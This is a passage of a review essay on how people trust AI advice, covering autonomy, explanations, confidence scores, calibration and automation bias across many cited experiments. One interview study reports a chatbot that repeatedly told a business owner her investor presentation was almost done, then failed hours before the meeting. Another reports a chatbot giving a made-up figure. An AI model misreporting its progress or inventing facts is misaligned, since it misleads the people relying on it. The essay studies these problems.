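However, people did not need to edit well for this to happen. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that people often make an algorithm's forecasts worse by adjusting them, but expected the benefit of using the algorithm at all to outweigh that damage, especially if people could make only small changes. Someone who can move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles can add no more than that to its error. In the third study, limiting the size of adjustments improved performance in the long run, once people had received feedback.

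In the second study, the size of the permitted adjustments made little difference to how often people chose the algorithm. The researchers concluded that participants wanted some control over the outcome but not necessarily more of it. In the third study, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, about equally so whether or not their changes were limited. They were also more likely to believe that the algorithm was better than they were. None of this seems specific to machines, since people in a supplementary study also preferred to use a previous participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

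These results do not fit the hypothesis well. Participants had no information that the model lacked, so they had little basis for telling its good forecasts from its bad ones. A small amount of control still helped them, because it made them more willing to rely on the model, which was more accurate than they were. This resembles the reversed version of the invented example, in which people who are poor at telling good advice from bad gain by accepting more of it. The clothing shoppers also accepted more advice when they felt in control, but they had private knowledge to draw on.

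### More options to choose from

A third way to give people control is to show them several recommendations instead of one. In the conference paper *Let me decide*, Newman, Haran and Fink had 240 participants enter their vacation preferences on a website and then choose a vacation. The researchers varied how many recommendations each person saw, and people were more likely to accept one when they saw more. They give their conclusion in the subtitle of a journal article on the same question, *Let me decide: Increasing user autonomy increases recommendation acceptance* (Fink, Newman and Haran, 2024).

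Autonomy may not be the whole explanation. If each recommended vacation has an independent 20 percent chance of being one that a person would have picked anyway, the chance that at least one of five recommendations matches is 67 percent. Offering more recommendations would then raise acceptance even if people felt no more autonomous.

The conference experiment also measured acceptance rather than accuracy. There is no correct choice of vacation, though a researcher could ask people afterwards whether they had enjoyed theirs. More acceptance may be enough for a company selling vacations, but it helps travelers only if the recommendations are good or if having several makes it easier to spot the right one.

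The effect of limiting people's options also depends on which ones the AI removes. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, the AI never removed the right action. If it sometimes had, limiting options could have lowered accuracy as well as autonomy, and people would have had no way to correct the mistake.

### Control over the system

Recommender systems select the news, videos and products that people see, but usually reveal little about how. Two possible remedies are telling people more and giving them settings to change. In *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to separate the effects of the two.

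Researchers created five versions of a news website. The first went straight to the recommended headlines. The second began with a notice about how the site used personal data, which readers could view but not refuse. The third let readers accept or decline data collection. The fourth kept the view-only notice but let readers set how much of their news the algorithm selected. The fifth offered both kinds of control. They planned to recruit 500 people, show each of them one version, and ask how much influence they felt they had over the system and how far they trusted it. The paper presents work in progress and gives no results. A notice that readers can't refuse might make them feel better informed or mostly remind them that they have no say.

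The design called for every version to end with the same 12 headlines, whatever readers had chosen. This was a sensible way to ensure that differences in feeling came from the process and not from the news itself. It also meant that readers might feel more in control without having any more control, and that the experiment could not show whether control leads to a better choice of news.

Some of the same researchers later tried out controls designed to let users see their effects. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, showed 19 people an interactive mock-up that looked like TikTok. Sliders set how much weight the system should give to five kinds of data, such as search history and demographics. An icon on each video showed which kind of data had contributed most to its recommendation, and a log connected users' actions to changes in what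 they saw. If someone turned up the weight on their past clicks and likes, more videos should carry the icon for that kind of data.

In interviews, participants said that such features helped them understand how their actions influenced the recommendations and made them trust the system more. Whether that trust is justified depends on how well the system works, but users who can change a setting and see what happens can test their understanding, which a notice doesn't let them do. The interviews covered perceptions, so they are not evidence that anyone would make better choices.

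### Explanations

Explanations might make people feel more competent, and also more autonomous, because they give people reasons to agree or disagree. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on autonomy with 557 students, most of them in business programs. Each student read ten workplace scenarios, such as hiring or choosing a supplier, each with an AI recommendation. Half saw six to eight bullet points explaining the AI's reasoning, and the rest saw only a brief statement. All the students then rated their agreement with statements such as "I would feel this decision is MY decision".

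Students who saw detailed explanations felt slightly less autonomous, averaging 3.73 on a five-point scale compared with 3.84 for the others. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = −0.19). A randomly chosen student who didn't see the detailed explanations would report more autonomy than one who did about 55 percent of the time. When the researchers tested the six scenarios separately, the difference went in the same direction in all of them but was statistically significant in only two.

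The explanations had no detectable effect on felt competence. At the end of the session, the two groups were about equally likely to say that working with AI made them feel capable and confident. So one of the two parts of empowerment can change without the other, and a study that measures only one may miss a change in the other.

Margondai and colleagues suggest that a long list of reasons gives people the impression that the AI has already done the analysis, leaving them to approve it. Explanations probably had little effect on the sense of autonomy of students who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait associated with curiosity, but lowered it by 0.16 points among the other students. Margondai and colleagues report an increase in the high-openness group, but it was only 0.06 points, well within what chance could produce in a group of 182.

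A smaller experiment had more favorable results. In *How Can Users Maintain Self-Determination in AI Recommender Systems?*, Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2024) exposed 77 participants to different versions of online shopping. AI recommendations were associated with heteronomy, the feeling that something outside oneself is steering one's choices, and through it with impulsive buying. Explanations weakened the association. The two experiments may not conflict, because learning why a product has appeared may help a shopper resist it, while a student who reads eight good reasons for hiring someone may feel there is nothing left to decide.

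Neither experiment measured whether people's decisions were correct. Margondai and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues, with more than 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, whether or not they were correct, and did not improve the performance of human-AI teams. In the used-car experiment described earlier, people who saw explanations and separate verdicts also accepted more advice, both correct and incorrect. Together, these results suggest that explanations can make people follow an AI more while feeling that the decision is less their own.

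### Repeated use

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, and first impressions may not last. *The Human Factor in AI Integration*, a doctoral thesis (Francis Xavier, 2025), reports three studies with 1,456 participants in total. In the first, which compared professionals in the United Kingdom and Mexico, using AI support for the first time slightly raised participants' sense of autonomy but did not change their overall creative self-efficacy (confidence in their ability to come up with new ideas). In the second, participants used AI over several sessions. Their sense of autonomy fell at first, especially among men, and recovered as they got used to the AI.

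A one-session experiment could therefore measure people during a temporary dip. The recovery may mean that people have learned when to overrule the AI, or just that they have stopped noticing its influence.

The third study looked at who changes their decisions after receiving AI advice. Highly mindful people with little creative confidence and a cooperative outlook were the most likely to follow it. Confident, independent-minded people resisted it, much as people who feel powerful tend to resist advice from other people. In the forecasting experiments, by contrast, a little control led people to accept more advice. The difference may arise because confidence in one's own ability makes advice seem less necessary, while control over the advice makes it seem less risky to use.

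Over longer periods, feeling empowered may also affect how people respond to an AI's mistakes. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, based on diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. Most of the researchers worked at Google or at the research firm Gemic. Participants commonly felt that AI had made them more able to shape their lives by helping them complete tasks, think more clearly or handle relationships. Those who felt this way did not change their use of AI much, even after serious failures.

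One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was almost done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her far more in other parts of her life. A medical student who received a made-up figure when he asked about investing laughed it off, saying, "It isn't supposed to be reliable."

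The student's attitude could be a sign of good calibration if he now checks the chatbot's figures. But he noticed this error only after a long exchange, and he said it had not made him more cautious. The study also included only people who used chatbots every day. Anyone who had stopped using them because of errors would not have been in it, so it can't show how common it is for people to dismiss mistakes.

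Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling more capable may not make people more capable in the long run, and that working with AI can inflate people's confidence in their abilities. Some participants shared the worry. One man who used AI for data analysis said he had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum, for fear of "getting dumb". *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) formally models a related loss. In the model, people remain free to ignore each piece of advice, but they rely on advice more the more they use it, and so become less able to secure what they want by their own choices.

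## How users adjust their trust, case by case and over time

The business owner whose chatbot never delivered her presentation kept using it. That was sensible only if the failure had taught her which jobs not to give it. Calibrated trust depends on this kind of learning, which happens both during decisions and between them.

The nurse starts her first month with the risk tool with an expectation of how reliable it is, which may come from a training session, a colleague or the manufacturer's accuracy figure. To set that expectation correctly, she needs to know how often the tool is right and for which patients it tends to be wrong. If nobody tells her, she will probably start from her general attitude toward technology.

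She needs some sign of whether a rating is more or less reliable than usual, such as a confidence score or a prescription that she knows makes the ratings less accurate. Without one, she can only trust every rating equally. She then weighs the rating against her own reading of the chart, which requires knowing how often she is right about patients like this one. She also needs the time and authority to overrule the tool, or she may follow a rating she doubts.

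Afterward, she needs to find out who was right, and often she can't. If she calls the physician and the physician treats the patient, nobody learns whether the patient would have been fine untreated. Without feedback, she can judge the ratings by little except how plausible they look. When she does hear of a mistake, she has to connect it with the kind of patient the tool got wrong. If she remembers only that the tool was wrong, she will trust it less for everyone, including the patients for whom it is reliable.

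### Trust in the AI and confidence in oneself

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray used a simulated pasteurization plant to study how people choose between automation and manual control. Operators could control parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. They tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than their own manual control, and to take over when they had more confidence in themselves. An operator who distrusted the automation might therefore still use it if he trusted himself even less.

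Users therefore have to calibrate their judgment of both the AI and themselves. If there are two possible answers and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the user's, the AI is more likely to be right in a disagreement whenever it is more accurate than the user. In the earlier example, the tool was right for 80 patients in 100 and the nurse for 70, so the tool was right in 63 percent of their disagreements. If the nurse knows the tool's accuracy but believes that she is right for 90 patients in 100, she will keep her own answer when they disagree and be wrong 63 percent of the time. She would make the same mistake if she judged herself correctly but thought the tool was right for only 60 patients in 100. Telling her more about the tool would help only in the second case.

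Users weigh their trust in the AI against how competent they feel, which is one of the two parts of user empowerment. Anything that makes them feel more competent without making them more skilled will shift them toward their own answers, unless it raises their trust in the AI just as much.

### Confidence scores

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each answer, an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. The scores are calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the answers with a score of 80 percent are right. Because the scores vary from case to case, they seem to be what the nurse needs.

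In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early test of such scores with 72 people recruited online. Participants read eight facts about a person from 1994 US census data, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, they completed 40 more. Each time, they made their own prediction first and then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half also saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the AI was right about similar people.

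The AI's confidence scores calibrated participants' trust. When the AI's confidence was above 80 percent, participants who saw the scores used its answers more often than those who didn't. When it was below 60 percent, those who saw the scores seemed to use its answers slightly less often. Participants without scores relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. But the scores did not make the final decisions more accurate.

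The likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both the participants and the AI. When the score was high, participants were usually right too, so there were few disagreements that the score could help resolve. When the score was low, their own answers were no better than the AI's.

Changes in reliance have little effect in such cases. If users become more willing to accept all advice, correct or wrong, by the same amount d, decision quality in disagreement cases changes by (2p − 1)·d, where p is the share of those cases in which the advice is correct. When p is 0.55, rejecting an extra 20 percent of the advice lowers decision quality in those cases by only two points. When p is 0.90, accepting an extra 20 percent raises it by 16 points, but by less than two points overall if only one case in ten is a disagreement.

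Scores should help more when people's mistakes differ from the AI's. Zhang and colleagues tried to create such a difference by training a second AI without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and telling participants what it lacked. This had no detectable effect on accuracy. However, the second AI was almost as accurate as the first (83 percent versus 84), so the extra fact gave participants little to add. The experiment also had only nine people in each of its eight versions, so it could have missed a modest effect.

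Zhang and colleagues had checked that their scores were accurate, which users can rarely do. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when confidence scores are inaccurate. They asked 126 people to say which of three cities a photograph showed, with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. The AI's confidence scores averaged 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group.

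| Average confidence score | Adoption of the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Only about a quarter of the people shown inaccurate scores noticed the problem. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI's scores were too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback on the practice tasks. About three-quarters of those shown inaccurate scores recognized the problem, but their results did not improve significantly. They lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its scores, although the answers were as good as before, instead of adjusting for the error, for example by subtracting ten points from scores that ran ten points too high. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked specificity, because a fault in one function lowered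 their trust in another.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, looked at single answers instead of averages. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The advice was right for ten puzzles, or 50 percent, compared with about 26 percent for people working alone in a pilot study. The label matched the advice for eight puzzles (high confidence when the advice was correct, low when it was wrong), was reversed for seven, and was medium for five.

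When the labels matched, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice (95 percent confidence interval, 18 to 23), compared with only two points, which could have been chance, when the labels didn't match. Participants abandoned correct first answers more often when wrong advice had a high-confidence label. The labels had a larger effect when the advice was correct. Participants whose first answer was wrong usually switched to correct advice if it was labeled high-confidence and usually rejected it if it was labeled low-confidence.

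So participants relied heavily on the labels, which means trust calibration depends partly on the AI's display. When people who know little about logic puzzles follow the labels, how well they tell good advice from bad depends on how accurate the labels are. Participants also judged the advice's usefulness largely by its label, rating high-confidence advice an average of 2.48 on a four-point scale and low-confidence advice 1.87. Whether the label matched the advice made much less difference (2.21 versus 2.09).

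Even perfectly calibrated scores would not remove the problem entirely. If an AI gives ten answers a score of 60 percent, about six of them will be right, and a user who treats 60 percent as a warning may reject all six. In the experiment, the matching and mismatched labels appeared on different puzzles, so the puzzles themselves may explain part of the gap. Everyone also saw both kinds of label in one sitting, so the results don't show how people would adapt to a system whose labels were consistently good or consistently bad.

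People may misread even accurate probabilities. According to prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks, they treat very high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In a second experiment, people used repayment forecasts to decide on loans. Calibrating the forecasts was not enough to bring decisions into line with them. Decisions followed the forecasts more closely when the researchers also adjusted the displayed numbers to offset the expected misreading, so that a true 80 percent might appear as 90, though people's stated trust did not change.

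However, people can follow a forecast more closely without making better decisions. Deliberately overstating probabilities would also mislead anyone who took the numbers at face value, as the puzzle experiment suggests many people would.

### Calibrating confidence in oneself

Users have to compare the AI's accuracy with their own, and even a perfect score for the AI covers only the first. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) used the same income-prediction task to study how well people judge their own accuracy. In the first of their three experiments, with 94 people, those whose confidence in their own answers was further from their actual accuracy made more mistakes, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. This may partly reflect skill, because people who are bad at the task tend to make more mistakes of both kinds and to overrate themselves.

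In the second experiment, 241 people made predictions without an AI. One group had to think of reasons each answer might be wrong, and another bet coins on their answers. A third group did 20 extra cases beforehand, learning after each one whether they had been right and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. A control group did none of this. All three exercises raised accuracy, and all but the betting improved the match between confidence and accuracy.

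The control group's confidence was the worst calibrated, yet its members were more convinced that their confidence was appropriate than were the people whose calibration had improved. Users' belief that they are well calibrated is therefore poor evidence that they are.

The third experiment added an AI that was right in 15 of 20 cases and displayed accurate confidence scores. About half of the 117 participants did the feedback exercise first. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they were more likely than the others to choose whichever answer had the higher confidence, theirs or the AI's. They made fewer mistakes than the others when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong. Their final decisions were more accurate than those of the other group, and more accurate than the AI alone.

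Better reliance probably explains only a small part of this. The feedback group was already right 78 percent of the time before seeing any advice, compared with 75 percent for the AI. When participants initially disagreed with the AI, the share of correct final decisions (Q in the model above) did not differ significantly between the two groups. The exercise seems to have worked mainly as practice at predicting incomes.

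Following the more confident side also led to mistakes. In seven of the 20 cases, the AI's confidence was misleading because six correct answers had low confidence scores and one wrong answer had a high score. The feedback group made more mistakes than the other group in those cases.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, got less encouraging results from a similar exercise. They first had 128 people predict incomes in 20 cases without an AI and gave them feedback after each one. They called people overconfident if their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by more than five percentage points. By that standard, 116 were overconfident, 11 were well calibrated and one was underconfident.

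In their second study, 159 people did the same exercise, learned which of these labels applied to them, and then did 20 more cases. The 53 who worked without an AI did no better than before. Their accuracy was 60 percent, compared with 62 percent during the exercise, and 44 of them were overconfident, compared with 42. Telling people they were overconfident was apparently not enough to change them. However, everyone in the study did the exercise, so unlike the experiments by Ma and colleagues, it had no control group to show how people would have done without it.

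Another 53 people saw an AI's answer and confidence score after making each of their own predictions. Their accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent, and the number who were overconfident fell from 49 to 25. Cau and Spano attribute this to participants aligning too closely with the AI's answers and confidence, rather than critically assessing its advice. Their confidence became more realistic because the AI's was realistic, and the same habit could have made them worse with a poorly calibrated AI. They would still have done better by always following the AI in the study, which was right in 75 percent of cases.

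Cau and Spano also compared people with different thinking styles. Those with a high need for cognition, who enjoy mentally demanding work, rated their own accuracy higher than others rated theirs and felt more positive, but they were no more accurate. Those who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to weigh evidence against a favored belief, were more accurate. They also agreed with the AI more, rejected less of its correct advice and felt more autonomous in their decisions.

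People who enjoy thinking felt more competent but did not perform better. Among open-minded people, a stronger sense of autonomy was associated with better use of advice. The hypothesis would predict this pattern if open-minded people are better calibrated. But these are correlations, and the open-minded group had also done somewhat better during the exercise, before any AI was involved.

### Learning before and during use

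Developers can try to set users' expectations before they start using an AI. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of introduction in a preregistered experiment, meaning they recorded their plan in advance. They showed 15 images of skin lesions to each of 418 people in the United Kingdom, who were not chosen for medical expertise. Each image came with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score for that prediction and a map of the image areas that had influenced it.

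All participants learned the system's overall accuracy. The introductions differed in what else they included:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the AI was confident
- two in which it was not
- one of each
- one of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a great deal

Participants then rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was. Only the demonstration of the system's limits reliably affected how closely these ratings matched the AI's performance, mainly when compared with seeing no examples. This effect appeared in only about half of the analyses, which used different measures of performance, and did not appear in a general questionnaire about trust in the system. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference.

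Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that people became better calibrated over the 15 cases. This isn't surprising, because participants never learned which predictions were right. The statistical models for tracking calibration over time didn't give reliable estimates, so the study could have missed a small improvement.

Each participant saw one of five sets of images, and the AI was right more often in some sets than in others. The set explained about 31 percent of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, compared with about 3 percent for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people encounter matter more than what they hear beforehand. But because performance differed between sets, the gap would differ too, even if everyone trusted every set equally. The set explained only about 6 percent of the variation in trust itself, so trust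 followed quality weakly at best.

Clinicians did receive feedback in the experiment reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it, then learned whether it had been correct and gained or lost ten points.

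On average, trust followed the quality of the advice. On a seven-point scale, it was about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations, even though participants gave their ratings before learning the answer. Their decisions followed quality less well than one might hope. They accepted 50 percent of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16 percent of the correct ones. (These figures count 50 decisions that participants failed to record in time as rejections.)

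That is a discrimination of about 0.34, although it covers all cases, not just disagreements, because participants didn't give their own diagnoses first. They made the right choice 66 percent of the time, while rejecting every recommendation would have been right 52 percent of the time. So they could tell good advice from bad to a useful extent, but they often didn't reject a recommendation even when they trusted it less. Few hospitals would use a tool that is wrong more than half the time, and clinicians might behave differently with a better one.

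There was no clear sign that feedback taught participants which recommendations to trust. Overall trust declined across one series of cases and stayed roughly level in the other. The difference in trust between correct and wrong recommendations did not detectably grow. Perhaps the cases had too little in common, so learning that the AI had misdiagnosed one complaint did little to help participants judge its diagnosis of the next. The difference in trust was also smaller for cases that participants found hard, where they probably needed advice most.

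In an exploratory analysis, the gap in trust between correct and wrong recommendations was wider among participants with more than ten years of experience, and among those with more self-confidence. If this held up, people who feel more capable would also tend to be better calibrated. But the questionnaire measured general confidence in life, such as trying again after others have given up, not competence at the task. The sample was also small, and the result concerns ratings of trust, not decisions to accept or reject recommendations.

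### Errors and new versions

Errors often affect trust more than successes do. Choudhury and colleagues cite research by Yang and colleagues in which people reacted especially strongly to automation failures. They also cite experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust was hard to rebuild after a system performed badly, and sometimes fell even as the system became more reliable. These reactions may be one source of algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. But Kahr and colleagues found that trust grew as people kept using an accurate AI.

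A simple model shows what the asymmetry can do. Let trust, T, be the user's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. After each correct answer it moves up by a small fraction, a, of its distance from 1, and after each wrong answer it moves down by a fraction, b, of its distance from 0. If r is the share of answers that are right, trust settles around

T = r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)·b)

When successes and errors count equally (a = b), trust T equals the AI's accuracy r, so trust is calibrated overall. If errors count three times as much as successes, a user's trust in an AI that is right 80 percent of the time will settle at only about 57 percent. More experience won't correct this, because each new error pulls trust back down.

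A strong reaction to one error can still be reasonable. If the nurse sees the tool miss a problem in a patient on a heart-slowing drug, she has reason to trust it less for every patient on that drug. Her mistake would be to trust it less for patients who don't take the drug as well.

What the nurse has learned can also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues note that frequent updates to an AI may confuse users, who may then accept or reject its recommendations at the wrong times even if it performs better overall. In an invented example, 20 of the nurse's 100 patients take heart-slowing drugs. The tool is right for only six of them but for 74 of the other 80. She has learned to rely on her own judgment for the patients on the drugs, where she is right for 16, and to follow the tool for the rest. Together they are right for 90 patients, compared with 80 for the tool alone.

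An update then raises the tool's overall accuracy from 80 to 90 percent. It is now right for 18 of the 20 patients on the drugs, but for only 72 of the other 80. If she keeps to her old rule, she will decide correctly for 88 patients instead of 90. She may take a long time to notice, because the tool improved on the patients whose ratings she has learned to ignore.

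## Over-reliance: when the feeling of competence comes from the AI

The nurse's rule about heart-slowing drugs had gone out of date, but it came from her own experience. People often ask an AI about things they know little about, and most of their confidence in the decision may then come from the AI's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

An older form of this problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself.

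### Errors of commission and omission

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people such as pilots use automated decision aids. They argued that these aids can remove human errors but also create opportunities for new ones. People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong cue from the aid, even when other evidence contradicts it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the aid did not flag a problem.

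Suppose the nurse's tool also sounds an alarm for patients in danger. If the alarm goes off by mistake and she gives a drug that the chart shows the patient doesn't need, she makes an error of commission. If it fails to go off for a patient whose pulse has been climbing all afternoon, and she doesn't look at the chart because she is waiting for the alarm, she makes an error of omission.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change how they performed. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues and made fewer errors.

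Feeling accountable for a decision is close to feeling that the decision is one's own, which is part of felt autonomy. So some kinds of empowerment might protect people from over-reliance. But the researchers found the link between feeling accountable and checking only in a later analysis of their data, and careful pilots may be more inclined to do both.

Pilots also tended to "remember" absent cues that they would have expected to see. People's accounts of what they checked are therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

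Research on advice can easily miss errors of omission, because the AI has not visibly advised anything. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment with ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Each reader examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, readers typically found 71 percent without the AI but only 39 percent with it. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

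In the Q formula, a missing prompt works like a recommendation to do nothing, so a reader who would have found the cancer alone but misses it with the AI counts as having accepted wrong advice.

### From a fluent answer to unearned confidence

Chatbots usually state their conclusions in clear, confident prose and give reasons. Someone who can follow the reasons may feel that she understands the question and is competent to decide it. She then sees less need to look for evidence against the answer. Her confidence comes to depend on how convincing the answer was, which may have little to do with whether it was right.

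Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation. Feeling doubt or conflict normally leads people to switch from intuition to deliberation, and Shaw and Nave suggest that a fluent, confident answer weakens this trigger. They distinguish surrender from offloading, in which people use a tool for part of a task, such as a calculator for a sum, but keep thinking about the problem themselves.

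Search engines can have a similar effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites a 2015 study by Fisher, Goddu and Keil in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. The usual explanation is that people mistake knowledge they can look up for knowledge they have. Chatbots may make this worse because they typically give a single answer, while a search can turn up sources that disagree.

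Researchers have tested only parts of this account. Their experiments measured how confident people were in their answers after deciding, which is narrower than feeling competent. These experiments can show that people's confidence did not match their accuracy, but not that feeling competent made them check less. People may also skip checking because they are in a hurry, and feel confident afterward.

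### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

In the first of three experiments by Shaw and Nave, 359 people answered seven questions of a kind that tends to lead people to a particular mistake. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

A third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on any question. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half of the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

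Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. They followed 92.7 percent of its correct advice and 79.8 percent of its wrong advice. Participants working alone answered 45.8 percent of questions correctly. Those with access answered 71.0 percent correctly when the chatbot was set to give correct advice and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong advice. These two scores include the questions on which they did not consult it.

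Some people who followed wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to choose anyway. If participants would otherwise have done as well on the questions they asked about as people without a chatbot, wrong advice lowered their accuracy on those questions from about 46 percent to about 19 percent. By this estimate, in about a third of the cases in which they followed wrong advice, they would have answered correctly without it.

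On the same assumption, participants accepted about 85 percent of correct advice and 59 percent of wrong advice when it differed from what they would have answered alone. Both rates are far above the 34 and 20 percent that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets, possibly because these participants did not have to commit to their own answer before seeing the chatbot's.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's overall confidence, which they rated at 77.0 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for people working alone. If the chatbot was right exactly half the time, its users' average accuracy was about 51 percent, only five points higher than that of people working alone, although their confidence was 12 points higher. People who had encountered more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

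People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often. They were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong, with the odds rising about 3.5-fold for each standard deviation of trust. In Shaw and Nave's combined data from 1,372 people, those with higher trust showed a larger difference in accuracy between correct and wrong advice, as would be expected if they accepted all advice more readily.

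However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. In the combined data, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test, and those who enjoyed effortful thinking, depended less on the chatbot's quality.

The second experiment, with 485 people, limited some of them to 30 seconds per question. On a question without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice were right 71.3 percent of the time when its advice was correct and 12.1 percent when it was wrong. So a chatbot can more than make up for a lack of time when its advice is correct.

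### Money and feedback

The third experiment tested whether incentives and feedback would make people more careful. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after every question whether they had been right. The other half got neither. Everyone also answered one question without the chatbot.

| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
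|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when it was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when it was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

When Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback, people followed more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice. The difference between the two rates rose from about 8 percentage points to 35. This suggests that much of the earlier over-reliance came from people not trying hard enough to tell good answers from bad, rather than from being unable to. Because they introduced the two together, their results don't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more.

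People with incentives and feedback still followed more than half of the wrong advice. Overall, they did no better with the chatbot than without it (63.3 percent versus 64.2), while the less motivated group gained about seven points. The motivated group knew more of the answers, so they had less to gain from correct advice and more to lose from wrong advice.

After every question in this experiment, Shaw and Nave asked people how confident they were. Confidence averaged 82 percent with the chatbot available and 78 percent without it. It was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong, even though people's accuracy was 74 percent when the chatbot was right and 38 percent when it was wrong. People were still somewhat more likely to be right when they felt surer.

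Shaw and Nave count every case in which someone followed a wrong answer as cognitive surrender, but they did not observe what people were thinking. Their count would also include people who checked the explanation carefully and found it persuasive, and people who had made the same mistake before asking the AI.

### Giving up "I don't know"

When people know they lack the knowledge to answer a question, the best decision is sometimes to decline or ask someone else, so a willingness to say "I don't know" is one sign of good calibration. Marcoccia and colleagues studied how AI affects this willingness in five experiments with 3,132 people.

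Participants answered six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online so that a language model would be likely to make up an answer. The model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. In all but the first experiment, participants saw wrong answers that the model had generated earlier.

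In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people who could consult it. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The other three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining.

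| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but gave fewer correct answers. They must also have abandoned answers that they knew or could have guessed correctly, because only replacing "I don't know" with wrong answers would have left the number of correct answers unchanged.

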